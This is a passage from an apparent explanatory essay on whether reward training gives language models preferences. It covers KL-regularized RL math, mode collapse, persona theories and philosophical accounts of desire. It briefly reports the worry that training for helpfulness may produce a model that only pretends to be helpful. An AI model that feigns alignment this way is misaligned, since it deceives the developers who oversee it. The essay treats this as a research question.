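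Selection matters more in longer replies. If one reply contained ten separate choices between tea and coffee, with a reward for each tea, author A's share would rise above 99.99%, because ten answers are much stronger evidence of who the author is than one. Author A would also change, picking tea 98.5% of the time instead of 90%. A long reply from a model at this optimum would therefore come from a recognizable author who was slightly more extreme than before.

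### Adding more authors

A defender of the selection view can reply that two authors are too few. Real training text has millions of authors, and some of them always drink tea. If the base model represents even a handful of these people, giving them more weight can produce any figure up to 100%, including 92.3%. The reply is reasonable, because nobody thinks the Assistant must exactly match one person in the training text.

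The view that reward selects among authors the model already knew can explain any result. If a model chooses between tea and coffee, any rate of choosing tea can be described as a mixture of an author who always picks tea and one who always picks coffee. For longer texts, we can imagine a separate author for each possible reply, who only ever writes that reply. As long as the base model gives every reply some probability, some weighting of these imaginary authors reproduces any trained model.

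Hubinger and colleagues warn that developers who reward helpfulness might get either a predictor conditioned on the text coming from a very helpful AI or one conditioned on it coming from an AI that is pretending to be helpful. Both would score well in training, so the reward doesn't determine which one the developers get, and the two could behave differently later.

The selection view becomes testable again if its defenders state in advance which authors the base model represents and what else those authors do. Suppose that author A writes "colour" 80% of the time and "color" otherwise, while author B writes "colour" only 10% of the time. Every answer in the training text includes the word, and each author's spelling is independent of the drink in the answer. The base model writes "colour" 52% of the time. If the selection view is right, rewarding tea increases author A's share, which should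 raise this rate to 67% even though the reward never depended on spelling. If training had only made the model more likely to write "tea", regardless of who would write it, the rate would stay at 52%.

The bird experiment is the same kind of test on a real language model, with bird names instead of tea and the number of states instead of spelling. The result matched the selection view's prediction, but the model was trained by imitation. To explain the reward-trained networks in the chest game, a defender of this view has to appeal to authors who were not in the data.

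### When the penalty shrinks

The strength of the penalty determines how much of the base model survives. These are the optimal policies in the tea example at different values of β:

| β | Tea overall | Author A's share | A's rate of tea | B's rate of tea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 62.0% | 60.0% | 90.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 72.9% | 67.8% | 93.7% | 29.2% |
| 1 | 81.6% | 74.0% | 96.1% | 40.5% |
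| 0.5 | 92.3% | 81.6% | 98.5% | 64.9% |
| 0.2 | 99.6% | 86.8% | 99.9% | 97.4% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 87.1% | 100% | 100% |

Author A's share never rises above 87.1%, the probability that A wrote a single answer known to be tea. However strong the reward is, it provides no more evidence about who is speaking than that one answer does. Small values of β instead change author B, who ends up ordering tea every time. With a weak penalty and short replies, the optimum therefore mostly selects answers rather than authors.

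Hubinger and colleagues describe training without the penalty as an infinite update, in which the model treats the evidence as absolute truth. The Bayesian reading and the language of choice differ most in this case, because the best policy always picks tea, even if its reward is only slightly higher. Korbak and colleagues note that even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring reply.

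In practice, developers often use penalties so weak that the optimum lies close to this extreme. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two replies under the optimal policy. The unknown total Z cancels out, which leaves

log [π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂)] = log [π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

At β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, a reply that scores 0.1 higher than an equally probable rival becomes more than 10⁴³ times as probable. A small reward gap can therefore outweigh a strong preference in the base model. If the base model gave one reply a million times the probability of another, a gap of 0.014 would be enough to reverse the order. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that any positive penalty leaves every reply some probability, provided the starting model did.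 That is true here too, but in practice users will never see a reply with a probability of 10⁻⁴³.

When two replies earn the same reward, the last term of the equation is zero, so the optimum keeps the base model's ratio between them at any value of β. For example, if the base model favors one brand of tea over another by 15 to 1, and both earn a reward of 1, the ratio stays the same. Equal rewards are common in RL with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer scores 1. The trained model's leaning among correct answers then comes entirely from the base model, as the selection view would have it.

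Real training does not always follow this rule. GX-Chen and colleagues trained the model Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model producing only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the base model favored, but others settled on 2. Equal rewards cannot make the less probable number the more probable one at the optimum, so something in the training process, perhaps chance in the early samples, must have led those runs to 2. Hubinger and colleagues had already noted that this loss of variety, called mode collapse, is one way trained models depart from the Bayesian ideal.

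Researchers disagree about how much a KL penalty can do to prevent collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward creates the pressure toward collapse, and that the penalty opposes this pressure without removing it. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that training aims to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues instead keep the penalty and adjust the rewards of good answers to make up for their different probabilities under the base model. In the number task, many runs with this change produced 1 and 2 about equally often. Collapse therefore results from particular objectives and training procedures, not from reward as such.

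The proof of Bayesian updating covers only training that uses an explicit penalty and runs to its optimum, so the formula describes a limit that actual models may never reach. Developers often stop training early. Hubinger and colleagues cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which an explicit penalty brought no more true reward than early stopping at the same distance from the starting model. They take this as a hint that the penalty and early stopping may work in much the same way.

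### Where strict conditioning fails

In the strictest form of the selection view, fine-tuning is only conditioning. The network keeps all its old hypotheses about who might be writing and in what setting, and training changes only how probable each one is. Marks and colleagues consider this "somewhat too strong" for the evidence, although it would simplify their own theory.

One reason Marks and colleagues offer concerns text outside any conversation. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a document with no user or Assistant in it. The document was titled as instructions for making anthrax and broke off at the second step. A predictor of documents should write that step, but the model always changed the subject. A conditioned predictor could behave like this only if training had changed its expectations about documents in general, not just about what the Assistant says. They also cite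 a coin-flip test in which the trained model's predictions were biased toward outcomes it preferred, and internal features that appear only after post-training. They suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the network writes. That explanation would keep the persona central but abandon the claim that the network is still a plain predictor.

*Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that models trained with RLHF were worse at predicting ordinary text, and remained worse even after researchers fine-tuned them to regain the skill. If RLHF had only changed how much weight the network gave to hypotheses it still held, this fine-tuning should have reversed the change. However, narrow training may simply have damaged the models' ability to predict text, which would not show that they had acquired preferences.

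Reward can produce goal-directed behavior without any personas to draw on. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that networks with random starting weights have learned to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games. They defend the selection view by arguing that a language model has an easier route to such behavior. It can already simulate people with goals flexibly, its post-training consists mostly of dialogues in which a helpful person could plausibly have said the Assistant's lines, and learning tends to adapt what is already there, as evolution turned one set of forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands.

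It is still unclear how much post-training adds. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pre-training text, and another in which small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to gain abilities from scratch. They expect that much longer post-training could make models less like personas. But their impression from working with the models, which is not based on measurement, is that the theory did not become noticeably worse at predicting behavior during 2025, when developers expanded post-training substantially.

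The looser claim, that post-training selects a persona and then refines it, fits more of the evidence than strict conditioning does, but it is also closer to the creation view. At β = 0.5, author B goes from ordering coffee four times in five to ordering tea about two times in three. Supporters of the selection view can call this a refined version of author B, while supporters of the creation view can call it a new preference under the old name. They disagree only about the name unless they say how much of a character must survive training for it to count as the same one.

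## The view that choosing is not yet preferring

If a chatbot picks tea every time, supporters of the creation view and the selection view can agree that the model, or the character it produces, prefers tea, but they disagree about where the preference came from. On the deflationary view, picking tea every time is not enough to count as preferring it. A thermostat turns the heating on whenever a room falls below 18 degrees, yet few people would say that it wants the room to be warm. Language models are much more complicated than thermostats, so a defender of the deflationary view has to say what a preference requires beyond reliable choice and show that trained models lack it.

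Butlin has offered the most detailed argument for the creation view, based on an account of agency, and also an argument for the deflationary view. *The agency in language agents* (2024) is about systems that combine a language model with other software, such as a memory and a loop that repeatedly asks the model what to do next. In the abstract, available on PhilPeople, Butlin notes that such systems may not be agents, since they select their outputs by querying a language model. Butlin still counts many of them as agents, including RLHF chatbots, but denies that being an agent is enough for having desires (see the lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*).

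### Radioman

The argument relies on a thought experiment by the philosopher Warren Quinn (1993). Radioman is in a mental state that causes him to turn a knob whenever he believes that a radio is off and that the knob will turn it on. He isn't hoping to hear music or the news, and he sees nothing good about a radio being on. The urge has no connection to anything else he cares about.

Radioman chooses reliably and uses his beliefs to do so, but intuitively he has no reason to turn on radios. Butlin concludes that a typical human desire does more than combine with beliefs to produce action. A model trained to say "tea" could be in Radioman's position. Training might raise its rate of choosing tea from 62% to 100% without changing anything else it does. The model might leave tea out when planning a pleasant afternoon, and still order tea after learning that the leaves had gone moldy.

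Butlin adds two conditions for desire. The first is that the system must use its goals in practical reasoning, so that the process selecting its actions succeeds or fails by how well those actions serve its goals. Text prediction succeeds when it matches the actual text. Suppose a story begins with Anna needing to catch the nine o'clock train, and the author makes her oversleep. A model that predicts this has succeeded, even though oversleeping doesn't help Anna catch the train. Whether a language model has also acquired the function of responding to a stated goal with outputs that serve it is therefore, for Butlin, an open empirical question. Reward training on long tasks looks like one way to acquire that function. In the chest game, for example, it improved the networks' play while making their forecasts worse.

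The second condition is that a system acquires and revises its desires through processes that tend to make them fit together. In people, many desires share a common reward signal, and frustration pushes people to revise desires that conflict. Their actions can strengthen a desire or let it fade, and on reflection they endorse some desires and repress others. Radioman's urge is isolated from his other concerns, as if none of these processes had shaped it.

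Butlin applies this condition to the "generative agents" of Park and colleagues (2023), 25 characters in a simulated town whose actions come from a language model. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited the others and collected their suggestions. In one respect these agents are closer to having desires than animals are, because their prompts state their goals explicitly. But the designers fixed those goals, and the agents reflect on their memories but not on their goals, so even a disastrous party would not change the character's goal. Butlin concludes that they are agents but probably don't have desires.

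### Whether reward training makes preferences fit together

A chatbot trained with RLHF is a different case, because its habits come from reward, which is one of the processes on Butlin's list. But a single reward model may not provide a common reward signal, because its scores depend on the prompt as well as the reply, and scores for different prompts can conflict. The reward model could favor tea for the prompt "Tea or coffee?", coffee for "Coffee or water?" and water for "Water or tea?". A chatbot that maximized these scores would choose in a circle, and the training would not penalize it. If a chatbot's choices are consistent, it is probably because the raters' choices were, or because the network applies what it learns from one prompt to others.

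Rewards for outcomes, by contrast, discourage circular choices. Suppose the model orders a drink through a software tool and earns 3 points if tea arrives, 2 for coffee and 1 for water, regardless of which other drinks were available. Choosing water over tea then earns 2 points less than choosing tea, so training discourages it. Rewarding the results of long tasks therefore comes closer to meeting Butlin's second condition than rewarding single replies does.

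Anything that works like frustration is harder to find in training. Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, points out that in simple forms of reward training the score arrives after the network has processed an input, so it changes the weights but not how the network processed that input. Butlin is discussing experiences that feel good or bad, but the point also applies to frustration, because the network never registers the low score that changes it. A network can respond to a failure that appears in its input, as the word "nothing" did in the chest game. But the networks in that game responded by changing tools, and they had no occasion to revise an aim.

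Some philosophers would require less for a system to have preferences. On one theory, desires are states of the brain's reward-learning system, and desiring something mainly consists in that system representing it as a reward. This theory is the most favorable to the creation view, but the case is still incomplete because a chatbot normally runs without the reward model after training. It would need its own internal representation of things as rewarding.

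### More permissive accounts of desire

Butlin's conditions may describe typical human desires rather than desire in general. Hunger looks like a counterexample, since nobody acquires it by reflecting on how it fits with their other aims. Butlin can reply that hunger is a basic drive rather than a desire, a distinction made in an earlier paper listed on PhilPeople, *Why Hunger is not a Desire* (2017). Anyone who thinks that a hungry baby wants milk will find this standard too strict. Under the second condition, whether a system has desires also depends on its history, as agency does in Butlin's account.

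Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, write that language agents "function as though they have desires and beliefs". In a forum version of the paper, they drop "function as though" and write that the agents have them. Someone who holds the deflationary view could accept only the first wording. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini defend the stronger claim by going through the leading theories of mind. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* summarizes their argument. A language agent stores its goals as English sentences that help cause its behavior, which fits theories that explain desire through internal representations. Its behavior also makes sense as a rational pursuit of those goals, which fits interpretationism, the view that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best make sense of what it does.

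Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add a "Reality Requirement" to avoid attributing minds to puppets and fictional characters. It says that something has no mental states of its own if someone else's beliefs and desires about its behavior explain everything it does. Ruth, the novelist's character who cannot stand coffee, fails this test because the novelist's ideas about her explain everything she does. Whether the Assistant passes depends on the network. If the network has beliefs and desires about what the Assistant will do, the Assistant fails as Ruth does. If the network only computes probabilities, it has no such beliefs or desires, and the Assistant passes. A character produced by a base model could pass in the same way, without reward training. The argument therefore supports the claim that trained models have preferences, but it doesn't support the creation view.

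Other philosophers explain desire through dispositions to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the simplest version is too permissive, because it implies that a woman who tends to stutter wants to stutter. In a better version, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Someone who wants a mango will go to the fridge, the store or a friend, depending on where they think the mangoes are.

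In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether language models have stable dispositions of this kind. They consider the evidence for internal representation strong. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers could read from its internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But training rewarded Othello-GPT for matching the recorded move, whether or not the move was good, so its detailed representation of the board is not evidence that it wants to win. Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about dispositions. They find language models' behavior in games suggestive of the planning that desires involve, but not decisive.

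Even interpretationism now gives less support for attributing minds to machines than it once did. Daniel Dennett, one of its best-known defenders, later suggested that genuine minds must be built from parts that themselves care in simpler ways. *Desire homuncularism*, a talk that develops this idea, cites the Go-playing system AlphaGo as something that does not "really care" and suggests that modern language models may not either.

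### Offering models what they prefer

On the better dispositional account, a model that really wants giant pandas to survive should work harder on an unrelated task when success would save some. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this prediction on seven post-trained models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and two versions of Qwen. They first asked each model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. From these choices they built a ranking that predicted 94% of the choices they had set aside for testing.

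The researchers then needed tasks on which effort makes a difference. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, the post that presents the study, reports that urging models to do their best did not raise scores on tests of science, mathematics and programming, but did improve four kinds of writing: persuasive essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese.

In a typical trial, the prompt described an essay competition on whether cities should replace street parking with bike lanes. If the model's essay won, a sponsor would pay for an intervention expected to save 60 giant pandas. A second prompt differed only in the prize, which came from the bottom third of the model's ranking instead of the top third. Three other language models judged the two essays without seeing the prizes. The researchers made similar comparisons for other changes to the prompt and checked whether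 59 features of the texts, such as length and use of rare words, moved in the direction the judges preferred.

| Comparison | How often the first text won, ignoring ties | Text features that moved the judges' way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-ranked prize or low-ranked prize | 51.2% | 52.5% |
| Plea for maximum effort or no plea | 76.8% | 88.1% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 66.1% |
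| Harmful prize or no prize | 40.5% | 40.7% |

Offering models a prize they preferred made almost no difference to how well they wrote essays. The 95% confidence interval for the preferred prize's win rate runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so a slight effect is possible, but not one close to that of a plea for effort. Models wrote no better for the chance to save 1,000 human lives than when nothing was at stake. They had room to improve, since the plea produced better essays than a standard prompt and the preferred prizes did not. Letting the models reason before writing did not change the result. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that choices between outcomes do not reveal desires of the kind that motivate people, and suggest assuming that these models have no desires until there is evidence that they do.

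The harmful prizes, which included funding for biological weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups, make that conclusion less secure. The researchers removed outright refusals before judging the texts. A model that writes a worse essay when success would pay for such weapons is acting much as a reluctant person would. Something similar may have happened with the policies that models ranked lowest. When two prizes were furthest apart in the rankings, the text written for the preferred one won 57.3% of the time, and the researchers attribute this to worse work for disliked policies rather than better work for liked ones.

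Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful prizes because post-training had probably taught the models to avoid such things, so the poor writing may be a weaker form of refusal. A further experiment could help separate this from a real aversion by offering a prize that would stop someone from building the weapons. A model that is averse to the weapons should write better for that prize, while a model with a habit of doing poor work whenever a prompt mentions weapons should write worse or no differently.

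### Other explanations for the missing effect

A commenter on the post objected that the models could probably tell that the competition was fake. The reply was that harmful prizes did change the writing in the same kind of prompt, and that in their written reasoning the models expressed belief in the scenario much more often than doubt. The second point is stronger because a model with a trained habit of avoiding harm might do so even in a story it does not believe, whereas a prize can only motivate a model that thinks someone might award it.

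The models may also have had a preference for following instructions that was stronger than the preferences the researchers tested. The essay prompts told them to "focus solely on the essay topic", and post-training rewards following instructions. If a model mainly wants to do what the user asks, a plea for effort changes the request, but a prize involving pandas does not. Similarly, doctors who treat every patient equally well may still care which charity receives their fee. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against preferences about pandas and policies than against a preference for doing as asked. It also had no human comparison group, so nobody knows how much such a prize would improve a person's essay on bike lanes.

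Other research seems to find the link between preference and behavior that Zhou and Ackerman did not. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. In separate sessions, the models chose between two tasks, expecting to carry out the one they picked. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task 12 points higher than the other on average. Ratings given before a task also had a correlation of 0.33 with overall performance.

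These results are compatible with the prize experiment. The reply to another commenter on *Do LLMs Have Desires?* notes that a model's rating of a task may partly be a forecast of how well it will do, whereas the prize experiment kept the task the same and varied only what success would bring. When Nahum and colleagues tried to raise motivation, for example by promising $1,000, the models reported being more motivated, but their work improved only in some cases. Telling them that there was "no point in trying hard" reliably made their work worse. Like a plea for effort, which is an instruction to do more, that prompt comes close to being an instruction, in this case to do less.

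Some of the ratings also look like represented preferences. The models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which a text-only system cannot do. Survey respondents expected a typical human to be keen on this task and a language model not to be. Across 60 tasks, the models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with what people thought would motivate a human and at 0.39 with what they thought would motivate a language model. A model could give ratings like these by reproducing what people usually write about such tasks.

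Neither study included a base model, so neither can show what post-training changed. Text prediction alone could produce the effect of the words "world-class", since text introduced as the work of an excellent writer tends to be better. A prize might also work on a base model, if people write better for causes they care about and the model imitates them. In that case, post-training would have weakened the link between what a character values and how hard it works. If prizes had no effect on base models either, the rankings might never have had any motivating force for post-training to remove. The prize experiment is evidence against treating a trained model's rankings as desires, but without a base-model comparison it cannot show whether reward training brought those models any closer to having desires.

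## Does the fall in variety show that a choice is being made?

If post-training makes a model choose tea over coffee, coffee should become rare in its answers. Researchers can check this by asking the same question many times before and after training. Trained models do tend to give less varied answers than base models. Some observers have taken this as a sign that trained models pursue particular outcomes, but other processes can also narrow a model's answers. An influential early example of this narrowing came from a model that OpenAI had not trained with RLHF.

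### A model with a favorite number

In November 2022, Janus, who had written *Simulators*, published an essay about text-davinci-002, a model that OpenAI offered to programmers. When Janus asked whether bugs are real, the model replied in nearly the same words each time that there is no one answer, and it gave many of the tokens a probability above 99%. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, it strongly favored 97, while the base model davinci spread its probabilities fairly evenly and slightly favored 42. Janus also changed some replies partway through, and the model's continuations often still ended with the same sentence. This behavior looked to Janus more like that of a goal-directed agent than a simulator, and the essay's title attributed it to RLHF.

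Janus later changed the essay's title. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), the copy on the website of Janus's employer, Conjecture, opens with a correction: credible sources had told Janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. According to comments on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI had used SFT on replies written by people and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. So imitation had produced the narrow answers, though reward may have contributed indirectly. Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the highly rated outputs came from "a mix of previously trained models". If OpenAI had trained some of those with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have copied their behavior.

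OpenAI did use RLHF on the next model, text-davinci-003. In *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, researchers at Conjecture gave it Janus's request for a number, and it did not collapse onto 97 as the earlier model had. Across four prompts, they found that the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the trained ones.

A commenter objected that the entropy of the next token is the wrong thing to measure. Paul Christiano had told Janus about a model at OpenAI that was trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment and ended its stories with a wedding party. Such a model might word each sentence in many ways, and so have normal entropy at each token, even though every story ends the same way. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates variety in token predictions from variety in finished outputs, and finds that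 SFT and reward-based training affect them differently.

### Same entropy, opposite answers

Lower entropy would not show that a model had started to choose, even if researchers measured it perfectly. Programs that draw text from a language model have a setting called temperature, T, which replaces each probability p with

p^(1/T) / Z

where Z is whatever total makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the model as it is. At 0.5, the tea model's probability of tea rises from 62% to 0.62² / (0.62² + 0.38²), or 73%. As the temperature approaches zero, the likeliest answer takes all the probability, so the base model says "tea" every time.

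At that setting the model has no entropy left, but it has learned nothing. Its weights are the same, and tea already ranked above coffee before the change. If this counted as acquiring a preference for tea, anyone could give a model preferences by changing a setting and remove them by changing it back.

Now suppose that developers train the model with a reward of 1 for coffee and 0 for tea. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β gives these results:

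| Change to the base model | Tea | Coffee | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62% | 38% | 0.96 bits |
| Temperature 0.32 | 82% | 18% | 0.68 bits |
| Temperature 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 bits |
| Reward for coffee, β = 2 | 49.7% | 50.3% | 1.00 bits |
| Reward for coffee, β = 0.5 | 18% | 82% | 0.68 bits |

A temperature of 0.32 and a reward for coffee at β = 0.5 produce exactly the same entropy, but the model usually outputs "tea" in the first case and "coffee" in the second. A weaker reward, at β = 2, puts coffee narrowly ahead and raises entropy. Measuring only entropy would miss both shifts from tea to coffee, so the direction in which the answers move is better evidence of a choice than the loss of variety.

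Changing the temperature multiplies the logarithm of the odds of tea against coffee by 1/T. This cannot change its sign, so whichever drink was more likely stays more likely. A reward adds (r_tea − r_coffee)/β to the logarithm, and if this term is negative and large enough, coffee becomes more likely even if tea was ahead before.

When the reward favors the answer the base model already preferred, a single prompt can't separate the two explanations. Rewarding tea at β = 0.5 raises its probability to 92.3%, and so does lowering the temperature to about 0.2. If the base model picks tea only 30% of the time when the question is about breakfast, however, the same temperature would lower that figure to about 1%, while the same reward would raise it to 76%. Researchers therefore need to compare many prompts, including some on which the base model prefers an answer other than the rewarded one.

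Entropy can also fall because the model imitates fewer authors. Author A alone has about half the entropy of the mixture, so a model that had settled on author A would look much less varied. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) describes early models trained on conflicting sources as having incoherent personalities, and instruction tuning as imposing a consistent persona. The selection view and the creation view therefore both predict a loss of variety.

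### What each stage of training removes

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) separated the effect of RLHF from that of the SFT before it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF, and sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts after each stage. For a given post, the RLHF summaries were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT summaries. There was no meaningful difference on a third measure, how often summaries contradicted or implied one another.

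The researchers also compared summaries of different posts, which were slightly more alike after RLHF. To find out whether the reward model was responsible, they had the SFT model write 16 summaries of each post and used the reward model to pick the best one. By the measures of wording and meaning, the picked summaries were at least as varied across posts as ordinary SFT summaries. Summaries of different posts therefore became more alike when the weights were trained on the reward model's scores, but not when the scores were only used to pick from what the SFT model wrote.

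In these experiments, a stronger KL penalty reduced the variety of summaries of a single post even further, although it should preserve variety. This suggests that the narrowing did not come only from the balance between reward and penalty. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in models trained to follow instructions, possibly because the study's measures suit short texts better. They measured how similar the summaries became to one another, but not what the summaries converged on.

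West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base Llama 3.1 model, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, to four post-trained versions. Three came from the Tülu recipe: one trained with SFT, one with DPO, and one with the full sequence of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The fourth was Meta's Llama-Instruct.

One task was to give a random whole number from 0 to 10. Over 1,500 draws from each model, the base models spread their answers fairly evenly, while the trained models gave 7 far more often than any other number. But 7 was already the base models' most common answer, so training had strengthened an existing tendency.

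Temperature alone does not explain the difference, though. West and Potts raised the temperature of the smaller trained models until their next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. The numbers these models produced were still less evenly distributed than the base model's, because much of the added probability went to tokens that were not valid answers. Janus had seen something similar in text-davinci-002, whose output changed little at a temperature of 1.4 and soon turned into incoherent text at 1.9.

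When the models wrote ten random numbers in a row, training changed the most common number of repeats. It was three for the base models, as it is for truly random sequences, and zero for every trained model. This included models trained only with SFT, so the change did not require a reward. Lowering the temperature of a model that picks numbers almost evenly would, if anything, produce more repeats, because its favorite number would come up more often. People also avoid repeats when they invent random sequences, so the trained models may have come to answer more like people.

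### Being predictable when it loses the game

West and Potts also had the models play two games in which a good player must be unpredictable. In rock paper scissors, the opponent could see the model's probabilities and played the move that beat its likeliest choice. In hide and seek, the opponent searched the place where the model was most likely to hide. These are the scores of the 70-billion-parameter models, as the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost:

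| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfectly random player | 0 | +71 |
| Base model | −15 | +51 |
| Tülu, SFT | −21 | +6 |
| Tülu, DPO | −34 | −30 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −34 | −34 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50 | −38 |

A player who wanted to win should have kept its moves as varied as possible, but post-training made the models' moves less varied. That is poor evidence that the models were pursuing the goal in the prompt. It doesn't rule out that they were, since people who want to win are often predictable too. The trained models became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, which West and Potts compare to a common human habit.

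The DPO version was already about as predictable as the one with reinforcement learning. Basic DPO lacks the feedback loop that the strongest argument for the creation view depends on, so these games do not show what that loop adds.

People compared four-line poems by the base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tülu model on four everyday topics. The base model wrote the most original poem on every topic but never the most pleasant one. Raters' overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). This suggests that the trained models moved toward a quality people prefer, but the evidence is weak because there were only four topics.

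### Raters who like the familiar

Raters may also reward sameness. Zhang and colleagues (2025), as summarized in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), argue that people comparing replies tend to prefer familiar text, so the comparisons used for RLHF and DPO favor the most typical replies. They call this preference typicality bias.

This bias could produce exactly the same result as a lower temperature. Suppose that raters don't care about tea or coffee but score each answer by how typical it is, with a reward of a log π₀(y), where π₀ is the starting model and a is the strength of the bias. The best policy under a KL penalty is then proportional to

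π₀(y) exp(a log π₀(y) / β) = π₀(y)^(1 + a/β)

If a equals β, the exponent is 2 and the probability of tea rises to 73%, just as it does at a temperature of 0.5. Although people gave the ratings and developers ran RLHF, the resulting model ranks the options in the same order as the starting model.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, requires no training. The user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee instead of one, with a probability for each, and a program draws one according to those probabilities. Asking for several answers may matter more than asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking for many answers without probabilities, using questions that have several correct answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities when asked only for answers and 87.2% when asked for probabilities as well.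 For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

A model that gives one answer again and again may still be able to produce the others. This fits both a habit of giving the most typical answer and a choice equally well, because someone who always chooses the same option can still name the alternatives.

### More reliable, with fewer problems solved

On tasks with a clear test of success, researchers can compare how often a model succeeds with how many different tasks it can solve at all. A model that solves a task on 5% of its attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 128 attempts, but will succeed on both of two attempts only 1 time in 400. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured both coverage, the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, and consistency, the chance that all of them do. It tested 14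 pairs of base and post-trained models on three sets of tasks that require using software tools over several steps.

One set of tasks was WebShop, a simulated online store. The trained version of Gemma-4-31B did better on a single attempt, but the base model overtook it in coverage at about three attempts. With 128 attempts, the base model solved over 85% of the tasks at least once, while the trained model solved 56%. At the smallest Gemma size, 4 billion parameters, the base model had still not caught up with the trained one after 128 attempts.

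The trained Gemma-4-31B had become more consistent in failure as well as in success:

| WebShop tasks solved in 128 attempts | Base model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every time | 0% | 26% |
| Sometimes | 87.6% | 30% |
| Never | 12.4% | 44% |

A chooser with a stable aim should act consistently, and base models were never nearly as consistent as the trained models. But an agent that wanted to complete a purchase would have no reason to settle on approaches that fail every time. Oh et al. conclude that post-training mostly strengthens a few behaviors the base model already had, and they cite other work in which post-training amplified wrong actions as well as right ones.

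The comparison is somewhat uneven. The researchers gave the base models extra instructions and more forgiving software, which raised their average coverage at 32 attempts from 15% to 49% on one set of tasks. They also switched off the trained models' extended reasoning. Because the developers had not published their full training recipes, the results can't show how much reward contributed.

Oh and colleagues also ran their own reinforcement learning on FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling through. In some runs they raised the temperature during training on problems the model kept failing and lowered it on problems it had mastered. Entropy fell steadily in the ordinary runs and stayed much higher in the adjusted ones, but both reached the same final success rate on validation problems. A model can therefore get just as good at reaching a goal while losing far less of its variety.

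Entropy can also fall when the rewards give no reason to choose one reply over another. Clay and colleagues trained a version of OLMo 3 on 100 mathematics prompts with random rewards. Its entropy still fell slightly, and its accuracy on grade-school mathematics dropped from 86% to about 32%. With random rewards on 10,000 varied prompts, entropy rose. Apparently, training on the narrow set of prompts reinforced whatever the model already tended to write.

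### Sharpening a model without training it

If reward training mainly strengthens what a base model already favors, sampling from the base model differently might give the same benefit. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Their program drafts an answer, repeatedly rewrites parts of it, and tends to keep versions that are more probable under the base model. This is meant to draw each whole answer with a probability proportional to p^α, where p is its probability under the base model and α is greater than 1. On reasoning tasks, the program's single answers were as accurate as those of a leading reinforcement learning method, and sometimes more accurate, without any reward or change to the weights. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports comparable accuracy from a faster method of sampling from the same distribution.

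As *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains, this differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each next token separately. The difference complicates the test of direction. Suppose that the tea model must also give a reason. Its tea answers, 62% of the total, divide evenly among ten reasons, while its coffee answers, the other 38%, always give the same one. Each complete tea answer then has a probability of 6.2%, far below the 38% of the single coffee answer. At a temperature of zero the model still begins with "tea". But with α = 4, the probability of coffee is

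0.38⁴ / (0.38⁴ + 10 × 0.062⁴) = 99.3%

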